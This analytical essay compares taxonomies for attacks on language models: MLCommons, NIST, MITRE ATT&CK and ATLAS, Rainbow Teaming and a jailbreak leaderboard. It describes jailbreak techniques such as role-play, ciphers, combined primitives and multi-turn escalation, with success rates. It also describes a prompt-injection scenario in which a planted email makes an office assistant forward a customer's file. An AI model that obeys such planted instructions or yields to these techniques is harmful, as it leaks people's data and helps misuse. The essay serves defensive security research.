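The taxonomy is thorough, but its scope is much narrower than a reader might expect. It leaves out attacks that span several turns of conversation, because these depend on the model's earlier replies and are hard to label one prompt at a time. It also leaves out tampering with training data, flaws in the surrounding software and deception aimed mainly at people.

Indirect prompt injection is also outside its scope, because the tree covers only attacks in which the user is the attacker. A model could resist every attack in the tree and still forward the broker's file. MLCommons is open about this, but a buyer who sees only a good jailbreak grade could easily miss it.

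Maple and colleagues also exclude multilingual and cross-lingual attacks from this version, a stranger omission because the sixth requirement names translation among the strategies that a taxonomy should cover. The gap is substantive because translation into a less common language is one of the standard examples of mismatched generalization.

### Style under the name of mechanism

The MLCommons categories arguably still describe how a prompt is written. Maple and colleagues state that an attack's place in the tree depends solely on observable properties of the prompt, but the mechanism that a repair must address is a property of the model. According to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, ciphers and odd spellings exploit the same gap in safety training, whereas the MLCommons tree puts them in different families. By that standard, the tree's leaves are techniques, which are more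 general than surface styles but don't explain why an attack works.

One of the splits, between plain and transfer perturbations, depends on whether someone edited the prompt by hand and whether it was meant for reuse, not on the text itself. A person and a program could produce the same paraphrase, word for word. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this difficulty by leaving the search method out of their classes.

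*Guarding the Guardrails*, like MLCommons, uses "mechanism" loosely. Its seven "mechanism-oriented" families include impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, names that describe what an attacker does at least as much as what goes wrong in the model.

Sorting by what people can see helps testers agree, however, because two testers who have to guess at events inside a model will often disagree. Damianakis and Psounis also write tests that a person can apply to the text alone. They had a language model label attacks using those tests, and on 300 examples its labels matched the first author's with a score of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques, where 1 is a perfect match. The first author helped design the scheme, so outsiders might agree less, but it would be hard to get close to those figures with categories that nobody can observe.

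The drawback is that the explanation attached to each category remains a hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues define attention dilution with a formula for how far a prompt draws a model's attention away from the harmful part. But the three authors classified attacks by applying their definitions to published methods and settling disagreements by discussion. That is a careful way to label papers, but it doesn't show that attention moved as the formula predicts in any particular model. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge the same limit, calling their six decisions a simplified model of behaviour, not of a model's architecture.

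Test results don't necessarily reveal the mechanism either. In the version 1.0 benchmark, encoded requests produced far fewer unsafe answers than role-play did, but Maple and colleagues caution that some models may have failed to decode them. A harmless answer to a cipher can come from a model too weak to decode it or from one that resisted the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* likewise reports that a way of packaging a prompt can work on one model and be nearly useless on another, a difference that a label based on the prompt alone can't capture.

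Grouping attacks by technique can be useful in practice even without a complete account of what happens inside a model. A developer mainly needs the same fix to work on every attack in a category. If training a model to refuse requests in one cipher also made it refuse requests in others, that would support grouping ciphers together. If the training also stopped attacks that use odd spellings, that would support Wei's broader explanation. A defence that worked on only one cipher would suggest that the category was too wide.

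### Attacks that researchers publish

Technique lists also depend on where their authors look. Maple and colleagues searched academic databases and public code collections for English-language sources from 2015 to 2025. They can add an attack from outside that search if the press covers it widely, practitioners take it up quickly or an outside body wants to benchmark it. The prevalence figures in the tree therefore measure how often each mechanism appears in this collection, not how often attackers use it. Zhou and colleagues included only papers with a clear attack method and quantitative tests, which is sensible for a survey but favours jailbreaks that suit a research paper.

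Damianakis and Psounis compared attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant protected by live defences. The competitors favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks underrepresented. One competition with one type of target doesn't establish what criminals do, but a developer who had trained only on the benchmarks would have prepared for a different mix of attacks from the one the competitors used.

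In principle, working from the top down should help researchers anticipate attacks that no one has published. The MLCommons rules limit this by requiring at least one documented attack for every leaf, so researchers can consider an unpublished mechanism but can't give it a permanent place in the tree. Damianakis and Psounis require at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents before they add a class. These rules keep speculation out of a taxonomy, but they also mean that testers have no category for a new class of attack until it has been reported, sometimes several times.

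## The case for listing techniques under the goals they serve

Security teams seldom choose between classifying attacks by goal and by technique, because their best-known frameworks use both. These frameworks divide an attack into steps, each with its own goal, such as getting into a network or getting data out of it. Some also list, under each goal, the techniques attackers have used to reach it. In principle, this combines the strengths of the two approaches.

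### The kill chain

The idea of dividing an attack into steps comes from the military. US doctrine has six steps for striking a target (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), and the sequence is called a *kill chain* because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) applies the idea to what an intruder has to do to break into a company's network.

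All three worked for Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. They were writing about well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. The usual response at the time was to wait for a break-in and then repair the flaw that had let the intruder in, which doesn't work well against a group that keeps returning with new methods. Their kill chain has seven stages, and they matched defences to each.

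| Stage | What the intruder does | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting staff email addresses | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | A vigilant user |
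| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a software flaw or by tricking a user | A software patch |
| Installation | Installs a program that keeps access open | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing that program from outside | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Does what they came to do, usually collecting data and sending it out | Audit logs |

A company that records its defenses in a table of attack techniques grouped by goal can see where it could stop an intruder, where it could only watch and where it could do neither.

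The paper's best-known claim is that one mitigation is enough to stop an attack, because the intruder has to get through every stage. Suppose a group has a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that no antivirus program recognises, but sends it from a mail server it has used before. If the target already blocks that server, the exploit never runs. Hutchins and colleagues argue that persistence therefore works against the attacker. Each attempt, even a failed one, reveals tools that defenders can look for next time, and replacing all of them is expensive.

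They illustrate this with three attempts by one group. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a new exploit while doing so. In March the group used the same exploit with a new delivery method that got past the earlier defences, but the defenders had a mitigation at another stage. By June the defenders had defences at every stage from weaponization to command and control. The example supports using several layers of defence rather than one, since the measure that worked in December failed three months later.

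The claim is close to true by definition, because a stage that the attacker can avoid isn't a link in the chain. But closing a stage completely is difficult. An email filter doesn't block delivery by USB stick, and Lockheed Martin's incident response team found that email and USB sticks were among the three most common means of delivery that these groups used between 2004 and 2010. To judge whether a stage is closed, a defender needs a list of the ways through it, which the kill chain doesn't include.

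### How ATT&CK arranges techniques

MITRE's ATT&CK supplies that list. MITRE created the first version in 2013 for exercises on part of its own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed names for what intruders do. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between two existing kinds of resource. Models such as the kill chain describe the general course of an attack but not the individual actions. Databases of software flaws and malware describe each one in detail but give little idea of when or why an attacker would use it.

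The ATT&CK matrix has a column for each tactic, with the techniques that serve it underneath. The Persistence column, for example, includes a technique in which an intruder schedules a task on the victim's computer. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which MITRE introduced in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour. The entries also list procedures from real attacks, and one procedure can involve several techniques.

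Maple and colleagues require each prompt in the MLCommons taxonomy to have exactly one place. But in ATT&CK, tactics work as tags, and a technique can have several. For example, MITRE notes that an intruder with stolen login details can use a valid account to get in, stay in, gain more permissions or avoid detection. ATT&CK lists all four uses under one entry with one identifier, so nobody has to decide which is the main one.

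However, which technique an action counts as can depend on the intruder's purpose. In an example from Strom and colleagues, deleting a file to cover one's tracks is a different technique from deleting it to destroy the victim's data, even if the command is the same. The problem of unseen motives returns here, but it is milder because an investigator can often work out why an intruder deleted a file from which file it was and what they did next.

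MITRE attaches its mitigations to techniques, not tactics, which avoids the main weakness of sorting by goal alone. The list of mitigations is also short. For business networks it had 41 entries in March 2020, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October give a total of 44, for 227 techniques. Many techniques therefore share a defence, such as dividing a network into separate segments, so a defender doesn't need a new product for every new technique.

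Strom and colleagues expected the tactics to remain "relatively static" because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. The release figures for ATT&CK's main matrix, which covers business networks, mostly support this prediction.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public version, May 2015 | 9 | 96 | None |
| Version 19, April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| Version 20, October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

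Some of the growth at both levels comes from wider scope. The first version of ATT&CK concentrated on Windows networks that an intruder had already entered, but the framework now also covers other operating systems, cloud services and an attacker's preparations.

MITRE has also changed how it divides the goals. Collection was once part of Exfiltration. MITRE separated them because intruders gather data and send it out at different times, and defenders can detect the two in different places. ATT&CK had no tactic for attackers who want to destroy or disrupt something until 2019, because MITRE had designed it mainly around the theft of information. MITRE then added Impact, where it also labelled each technique by the security property it attacks, either integrity or availability.

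### The end of Defense Evasion

The most recent change to the tactics is a good test of their stability. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, divided Defense Evasion, the tactic for avoiding detection, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April list the split first among the release's biggest changes. An intruder using Stealth blends in with normal activity and leaves the defences working, while one using Defense Impairment interferes with them, for example by switching off antivirus software or a firewall.

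*MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, a blog post by the software vendor D3 Security, reports the reasoning of a speaker who presented the change. The speaker argued that a tactic should be a goal, such as gaining access, whereas attackers try to evade defences throughout an attack. That is fair, but it applies equally to Stealth, since an intruder who wants to go unnoticed has to hide the whole time. A better argument for the split is that the two tactics call for different responses. The defender needs better detection if the alarms work but nobody can tell the intruder from an employee, but if someone has switched the alarms off, the defender needs to notice and restore them.

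Positive Technologies, a security company, says in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that MITRE based the split on the attacker's intent and that some techniques appear under both new tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's own lists contradict the second point, with 30 techniques under Stealth, 18 under Defense Impairment and none under both. Where one method could serve both purposes, MITRE has separate entries. For example, it classifies exploiting a software flaw in order to hide as "Exploitation for Stealth", and it has a new technique for exploiting one to disable a defence, described in MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026).

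Intent only partly explains how MITRE's scheme classifies these techniques. An intruder who clears the command history is practising Stealth, but one who stops the computer from recording that history, or who clears the Windows event logs, is impairing defences. All three probably intend to leave no evidence. The difference is whether the intruder interfered with something that defenders rely on for monitoring. An investigator can observe that more easily than a motive, so the new tactics should be easier to apply than a pure test of intent, although they give a little less information about why the intruder acted.

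The change also created work for users. Security teams label their intrusion detection rules with ATT&CK tactics and techniques to see what the rules cover. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for customers of the software company Elastic, explains how to find and relabel affected rules, because the company's editor no longer offers the older categories. According to Positive Technologies, MITRE also withdrew a technique called Impair Defenses, gave its contents new identifiers and published a conversion table.

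In April 2026, MITRE revised its tactics to better describe goals that attackers already had, and users had to update their records. Categories based on goals can therefore change even when the goals don't. Such changes are rare, though, while every release adds new techniques.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI

ATLAS applies the same design to attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 edition of its data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from using a public product to obtaining full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a stand-in model or tampering with the target's training data.

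Both of these date from May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Since early 2022, MITRE has added four tactics to ATLAS: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement (moving from one part of a system to another). All four have counterparts in ATT&CK, so chatbots and agents have not led MITRE to add any intermediate goal that ordinary network intruders didn't already have. This is some of the best evidence that goals last. It makes sense, because an agent with passwords and permissions is in many ways more like an employee's account than an image classifier.

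The techniques have changed much faster than the tactics. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, released in September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). It added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, but no tactics. By July 2026, ATLAS had gained one more tactic, Lateral Movement. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a single project with outside companies, begun in 2024, had contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques by May 2026. The version 5.0.0 totals probably include some of these, but almost all the growth is still in techniques and sub-techniques.

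MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, while Cunningham and Dotter say that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Monthly releases let defenders look up a new attack sooner, but they also mean that anyone who reports results by ATLAS technique needs to state which version they used.

ATLAS also has case studies, which describe real incidents and exercises by security researchers as a series of steps linked to techniques. Version 5.0.0 had 33, and the same project has helped add more than 20. The case studies show how the parts of an attack fit together, which a list of techniques leaves out.

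Since version 5.0.0, the data has included a grade for the evidence behind each technique. MITRE uses three:

- *Feasible*: someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The grades ease a problem with stricter lists such as Damianakis and Psounis's, which have no category for a new kind of attack until several sources have reported it. A new attack can enter ATLAS as soon as it works in the laboratory, with a label showing how little evidence there is. A defender with a small budget can filter the matrix and start with the techniques that attackers have used.

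The grades don't measure how common, difficult or harmful a technique is. Searching academic journals for information about a target's AI is only Feasible in MITRE's July data, although attackers can clearly do it. By MITRE's definition, one real incident is enough to make a technique Realized.

MITRE also handles new kinds of target differently from NIST. NIST's latest draft has a separate index for agents, whereas ATLAS, MITRE's catalog, can label a technique as applying to predictive, generative and agentic AI, so one that works against all three needs only one entry. This is probably more convenient for a defender whose product is partly a chatbot and partly an agent.

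ATLAS, however, had not adopted the split in ATT&CK by July 2026. It still had Defense Evasion, linked to the ATT&CK page that now describes Stealth. MITRE defines the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, so switching that software off has no obvious place in the list. Teams that use both frameworks have to remember that the two now divide these techniques differently. The ATT&CK matrix for mobile devices also kept the old tactic after the split.

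### The forwarded file as a chain

The attack on the insurance broker shows how well stages designed for network intrusions fit an attack on an AI assistant.

| What happens | Lockheed Martin's stage | Closest ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider learns that the office uses an assistant | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| The outsider writes a note containing instructions for the assistant | Weaponization | AI Attack Staging |
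| The note reaches the mailbox | Delivery | Initial Access |
| The assistant treats the note as orders | Exploitation | Execution |
| Nothing | Installation | Persistence |
| Nothing | Command and control | Command and Control |
| The assistant opens the customer's file | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| The assistant sends the file out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |
| The outsider borrows money in the customer's name | None | None |

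Hutchins and colleagues wrote that intruders can act on their objectives only after passing through the first six of the seven stages, but this attack skips two of them. The outsider doesn't need to install anything or keep a channel open, because the assistant already has access to the files and the note contains all the instructions. A broker who relied on spotting malware as it contacted its controller would miss this attack.

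The remaining stages are still useful. The broker could filter outside mail, keep the assistant from treating what it reads as orders, or require an employee's approval before the assistant sends a customer's file to a new address. Requiring approval is the most promising measure because it doesn't depend on how the outsider words the note, as long as the employee looks at the request before approving it.

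A more ambitious outsider might try to plant instructions in the assistant's memory so that they also affect later conversations. MITRE added a technique for this, AI Agent Context Poisoning, in version 5.0.0. Such an attack would have something like an installation stage, and the repair would include clearing the assistant's memory.

ATLAS gives the broker more detail than the kill chain. It separates opening the file from sending it, and version 5.0.0 has techniques for collecting data and for sending it out through an agent's tools. But some of its definitions fit this attack badly. MITRE describes Execution as running malicious code, but the note is ordinary prose. The short definition of Exfiltration covers stealing AI artifacts or information about the AI system. A customer's insurance file is neither, although the longer description is broad enough to include it. Howard and Longstaff's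 1998 scheme had the same problem with an attack written in plain sentences.

### Steps and harms

Someone who thinks of goals as harms may object that neither column of the table includes the fraud. A tactic indicates how far an attack has got, not how bad the outcome will be. For example, stealing the office's holiday rota and stealing every customer's bank details are both exfiltration. Strom and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to describe attacks from the attacker's point of view and contrast ATT&CK with models that start from the security properties a defender wants.

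For some purposes, that makes tactics the wrong kind of goal to classify by. Unlike the hazard categories in a safety benchmark, the tactics in ATLAS don't distinguish advice about weapons from defamation.

For stopping an attack, though, intermediate goals are more useful than final ones. The broker can act against an outsider who is trying to get data out of the office. By the time the outsider applies for a loan, the file is gone and only the lender can still stop the attack. A defender who needs both kinds of information can start with the asset, work out what harm its loss would do, and then use the tactics to trace how someone might reach it.

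### Attacks that skip or repeat steps

Real attacks are also less orderly than a chain. An intruder may look around a network, move to another computer and look around again. Hutchins and colleagues allowed for some of this by mentioning intruders who use the first computer only to reach others. MITRE goes further and treats the tactics in ATT&CK as unordered, because an attacker's immediate goals change during an operation and some tactics may never occur.

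Dropping the order makes the framework more realistic but weakens the claim that one mitigation will stop an attack. If an attacker can skip a tactic, blocking every technique under it may achieve nothing, as the broker's empty stages show.

A defender can look for a step that all the routes to a particular asset share, even if attacks in general don't pass through the same stages. Every planted email that tries to make an AI assistant forward a file succeeds only if the assistant sends the file, so a check at that point covers them all. The check doesn't cover an outsider who logs in with a stolen password and downloads the file, because that route never involves the assistant. Defenders can find such gaps only if they have a reasonably full list of techniques, which is a good reason to classify attacks by both goals and techniques.

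### Jailbreaks in a single prompt

Listing techniques under tactics is least helpful for jailbreaks, where the whole attack may be one message. The attacker then delivers the attack, exploits the model and reaches the objective in a single exchange, so defenders have few places to interrupt it.

If an attack has to pass five defences and each independently stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in 32, or about 3%, will get through. With only one such defence, half will. Assuming independence overstates the protection that five defences give, because one trick may defeat several of them, but the difference is still large.

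Jailbreakers can also repeat an attack more easily than spies can. Hutchins and colleagues relied on attackers having to reuse expensive tools that defenders could learn to recognise, but a jailbreaker can reword a request in seconds. If a defence stops half of all attempts, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could still notice a user who makes many suspicious requests, but only by looking for patterns across the whole account instead of judging each prompt alone.

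Tactics also do little to distinguish one jailbreak from another, because role-play and a cipher serve the same immediate goal. To tell jailbreaks apart, a developer still needs a list of techniques like the MLCommons taxonomy.

A jailbreak can nevertheless be one step in a longer attack on somebody else. In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE added a technique for generating content, which, according to Positive Technologies, includes text, sound and images that attackers make with or without AI. Version 20 added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. If a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to write a convincing email and then uses the email to break into a company, the company's security team can connect the email to the many steps that followed. The chatbot's developer usually sees only the prompt and has to decide whether to block it without knowing what comes next.

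## The case for crossing goals with techniques

ATT&CK lists a technique under a goal once someone has seen attackers use it for that purpose. Another option is to classify every attack by goal and technique separately, on a grid with goals as rows and techniques as columns. The grid has a cell for every pairing, including those nobody has tried.

Crossing goals with techniques suits jailbreaks better than tactics do, because role-play or a cipher can carry many different harmful requests. It also keeps information that is lost when results are sorted only by goal or only by technique. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, reports that one jailbreak attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. Both figures combine single messages with longer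 conversations, so Google can't tell from them alone which kind of attack to work on.

### A grid that directs the search

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used a grid to generate jailbreaks automatically. They crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role-play, misspellings and appeals to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far.

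In each round, the program picks an existing prompt and a target cell, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's risk category and then its style. The program tries the result on the model under test, and a second language model compares the answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. Automated searches without a grid often produce many variations of whatever worked first.

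After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models from Meta, and 98% worked against two other small models. The search kept only the best prompt for each cell, so these figures aren't ordinary attack success rates. They still suggest that those models were vulnerable to nearly every pairing of risk and style. The search also did worse when it could rewrite prompts only within their own cells, so an attack that worked for one pairing must often have helped to find attacks for others. Both results support treating the two axes as separate.

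A full grid can look more varied than it is, though. Styles overlap, since a role-play prompt can also contain misspellings. The search normally discarded rewrites that were too close to the original. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed that filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused effective ones in several cells. The labels are also less certain than they look, because each prompt took the label of the cell it was generated to fill. One of the automated judges checked that the answer matched the risk category, but there was no comparable check for style.

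A cell can also contain more than one effective prompt. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse prompts from 12 runs of the search, then tested it on prompts from three other runs. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, using the same 100 categories, the success rate rose to 39%.

The method works with other axes too. For cybersecurity, Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten MITRE tactics with prompt length. The tactics are intermediate goals, and prompt length is only a surface feature.

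### Attacks built from parts

Rainbow Teaming gives each prompt one style, but attackers often use several techniques at once. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) handle this in *AI Security Leaderboard* by breaking attacks into parts. Their organisation, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, wanted to compare how well leading models resist misuse.

The goals are 360 harmful requests written for the study, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The techniques come from a collection of 67 building blocks called primitives.

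| Kind of primitive | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the attacker's request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure without containing the request, such as a false claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the material, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the model's first answer |

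The researchers made each core strategy generic enough to fit any of the 360 requests. The technique therefore doesn't determine the goal, even though both arrive in the same message.

Each attack has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced tester. They called a combination a universal jailbreak for a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the domain's requests.

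Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the tester's 500 were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. No combination was universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Random assembly makes it easier to estimate what each primitive contributes. Timm and colleagues take the success rate of the combinations that include a primitive and subtract the rate of those that don't. The other ingredients vary independently, so their effects should roughly cancel out. Some primitives added nothing or even made attacks less successful, and the experienced tester had mostly left those out.

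### One attack, several techniques

A single prompt can put a request inside a story, add a false claim of authority and encode the text. If each attack can have only one category, someone has to file this prompt under role-play or encoding. If they choose encoding, they credit the cipher with a success that the story might have achieved alone, and the developer may fix the wrong weakness.

Jailbreaks often become more effective when attackers combine techniques, so Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations. MLCommons sets aside prompts that combine techniques when none dominates, which could leave out some of the attacks that matter most.

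The researchers also offer a way to compare mixed attacks without choosing a main technique. They divide the number of primitives that two attacks share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every attack contains. If two attacks have four primitives each and share two, their overlap is two sixths, or a third. The researchers use this score when estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model, so that ten versions of one idea don't count as ten separate weaknesses.

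However, the score weights all primitives equally, so sharing a minor follow-up counts as much as sharing a core strategy. It also can't replace categories for reporting results, because a table of 100 million combinations is too long to read. A developer can instead use the estimated effect of each primitive, but that average hides pairs of primitives that work only when combined.

### Intent spread over a conversation

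Attacks that take several messages are harder to fit into a single category. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) classified 45 of these methods in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*. Despite the title, they sort the methods by how the attacker spreads a harmful aim over one or more conversations, not by what the attacker intends, so a fraudster and a bomb-maker who proceed in the same way get the same label. Their categories would be the technique columns in a grid of goals and techniques.

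They give four dimensions, and a method can have several.

| Dimension | How the attacker organises the attack | Methods with this label | What a defender usually has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Earlier messages prepare the ground for a later request | 40 | The whole conversation |
| Strategy refinement | The attacker plans a route to the goal, and may revise it along the way | 32 | The whole conversation |
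| Trajectory branching | The attacker explores related conversations and uses each to guide the others | 8 | The related conversations together |
| Session splitting | The attacker divides the aim among separate conversations and combines the answers | 3 | All the separate conversations, linked |

The labels add up to 83 because 33 of the 45 methods have more than one. This overlap hasn't made the scheme hard to apply, since two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 assignments and settled the rest by discussion. A bigger weakness is that the dialogue escalation label applies to almost all the methods, so it does little on its own to distinguish them.

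Li and colleagues argue that a method's dimensions together determine how much of the interaction a defender must see. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss a request that the attacker has split across separate conversations, however well it recognises harmful text. This is a good reason to record every dimension, since a method filed only under escalation might also need a defence that links conversations.

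Their own list supports the argument most clearly for branching and splitting. All 11 methods with either label require a defender to connect several conversations. Escalation and refinement are less reliable guides to how much a defender needs to see. Of the 23 methods that combine only those two, 17 require the whole conversation, while the other six can be detected from a single message.

### Are the coordinates independent?

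A grid works best if any technique can serve any goal. Rainbow Teaming's safety grid and the AI Security Leaderboard come close to this because all their goals involve getting a model to produce forbidden material. NIST would put both grids entirely under misuse.

With a wider range of goals, many pairings of goal and technique make no sense. An attacker who works out whether someone's record was in the training data has breached privacy, but no version of that technique stops a service from working. NIST's 2025 index for generative AI would fill only 20 of 65 cells if it were laid out as a grid of its 13 attack classes against its five headings.

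Even where every pairing is possible, a technique may work better for some goals than for others. Timm and colleagues found primitives that raised success rates in all five domains and others whose effect varied by domain and model. In biology, none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although hundreds were universal in other domains.

Measurement error may explain part of that gap. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. But measurement error can't explain all of the gap, because ten of the tester's combinations had passed the threshold in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 was about as weak as its predecessor or weaker in the other four domains, so its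 developer probably strengthened its defences against biological misuse in particular.

Uneven results like these are a reason to use a grid, which shows exceptions such as biology. If each technique were equally effective for every goal, a developer could learn nearly everything from separate averages for each goal and each technique.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits that exception. It gives $58 as the cost of an attack on Grok 4.5 that works "across every domain we tested." In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a combination that is universal in at least one domain, and no universal combination was found for biology.

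### Reading an empty cell

People who favour grids can reply that an empty cell is useful because it shows a combination of goal and technique that a list of known attacks would leave out. Suppose the insurance broker has prepared for planted emails that make its assistant leak customer files. A grid would also have a cell for planted emails that stop the assistant from working, which the broker may never have considered.

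The meaning of the gap depends on its cause. The pairing may be impossible, nobody may have tried it, or testers may have tried and failed. The compilers may also have left it out, as NIST did with retraining attacks under misuse. The multi-turn list has only three methods for session splitting, which Li and colleagues attribute to a shortage of research, and they call for more standard software and datasets. The missing biological jailbreaks are much better evidence of resistance, because the researchers who looked for them tried 1,500 combinations.

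A weak search can also leave cells empty. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues looked for trivia questions that a model would get wrong, using a grid of topic, question word and length. Their full method filled 97% of the cells. A simpler version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, leaving gaps especially among short questions. Someone who had run only the simpler version might have concluded that the model was good at short questions.

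A grid meant to guide defenders should therefore mark impossible pairings differently from untested ones, and show the number of attempts wherever testers have failed. Even then, it can reveal gaps only among the goals and techniques its designers included. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which fixes its categories before the search begins and cannot add one when a new kind of attack appears.

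## Whether attack success varies more by goal or by technique

Researchers can measure whether goal or technique affects attack success more by testing each technique with each goal. If success rates vary widely by technique but little by goal, developers learn more from scores grouped by technique, and if the reverse is true, they learn more from scores grouped by goal.

### The MLCommons benchmark

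Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark varies both goal and technique. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger. They started from 264 seeds, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories. They left out specialized advice because the MLCommons standard requires only a disclaimer for such advice, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

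As in the first version, each model received every seed both plain and transformed by jailbreaks. The researchers built twelve attacks but dropped one from the analysis because of a limitation in their automated judge. The other eleven cover seven of the taxonomy's eight technique categories. In most hazard categories, a response counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave practical help with it.

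The main measure is again the resilience gap, the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since all eight models faced the same prompts, the overall average implies that the five larger ones had a mean gap of roughly zero. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, whether they failed to understand the transformed requests, or whether the judge misread their answers.

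### Plain and disguised requests

| Hazard | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
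| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Rates of unsafe responses differed by almost 19 points between hazards for plain requests, but by less than 8 points under attack. The technique categories differed much more. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which package a request in a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were 12.0% to 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests.

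The results suggest that the goal matters most when the attacker states it plainly, and the technique matters more once the attacker disguises it. A model that has learned to refuse requests about violent crime still has to recognise them, so its extra caution about violence has no effect if a story or a form hides the request well enough. That would explain why violent crime, by far the safest category in plain form, ended up close to sexual content, the least safe.

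Maple and colleagues give much the same explanation. They also point out that the gap is an absolute difference, so it has less room to grow for hazards that already draw many unsafe responses.

### Few attacks and selected seeds

The technique figures rest on only eleven attacks across seven categories, an average of fewer than two per category, so the role-play score may largely reflect one good role-play attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even a single attack's success varied substantially with its settings, in tests of two attack families on three open models. Maple and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on three development models, so their scores probably show each attack near its best.

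Other tests have found smaller differences between techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, where participants chose their own methods, success rates for the seven technique families ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. That range is about as narrow as the spread between hazards under attack in the MLCommons results.

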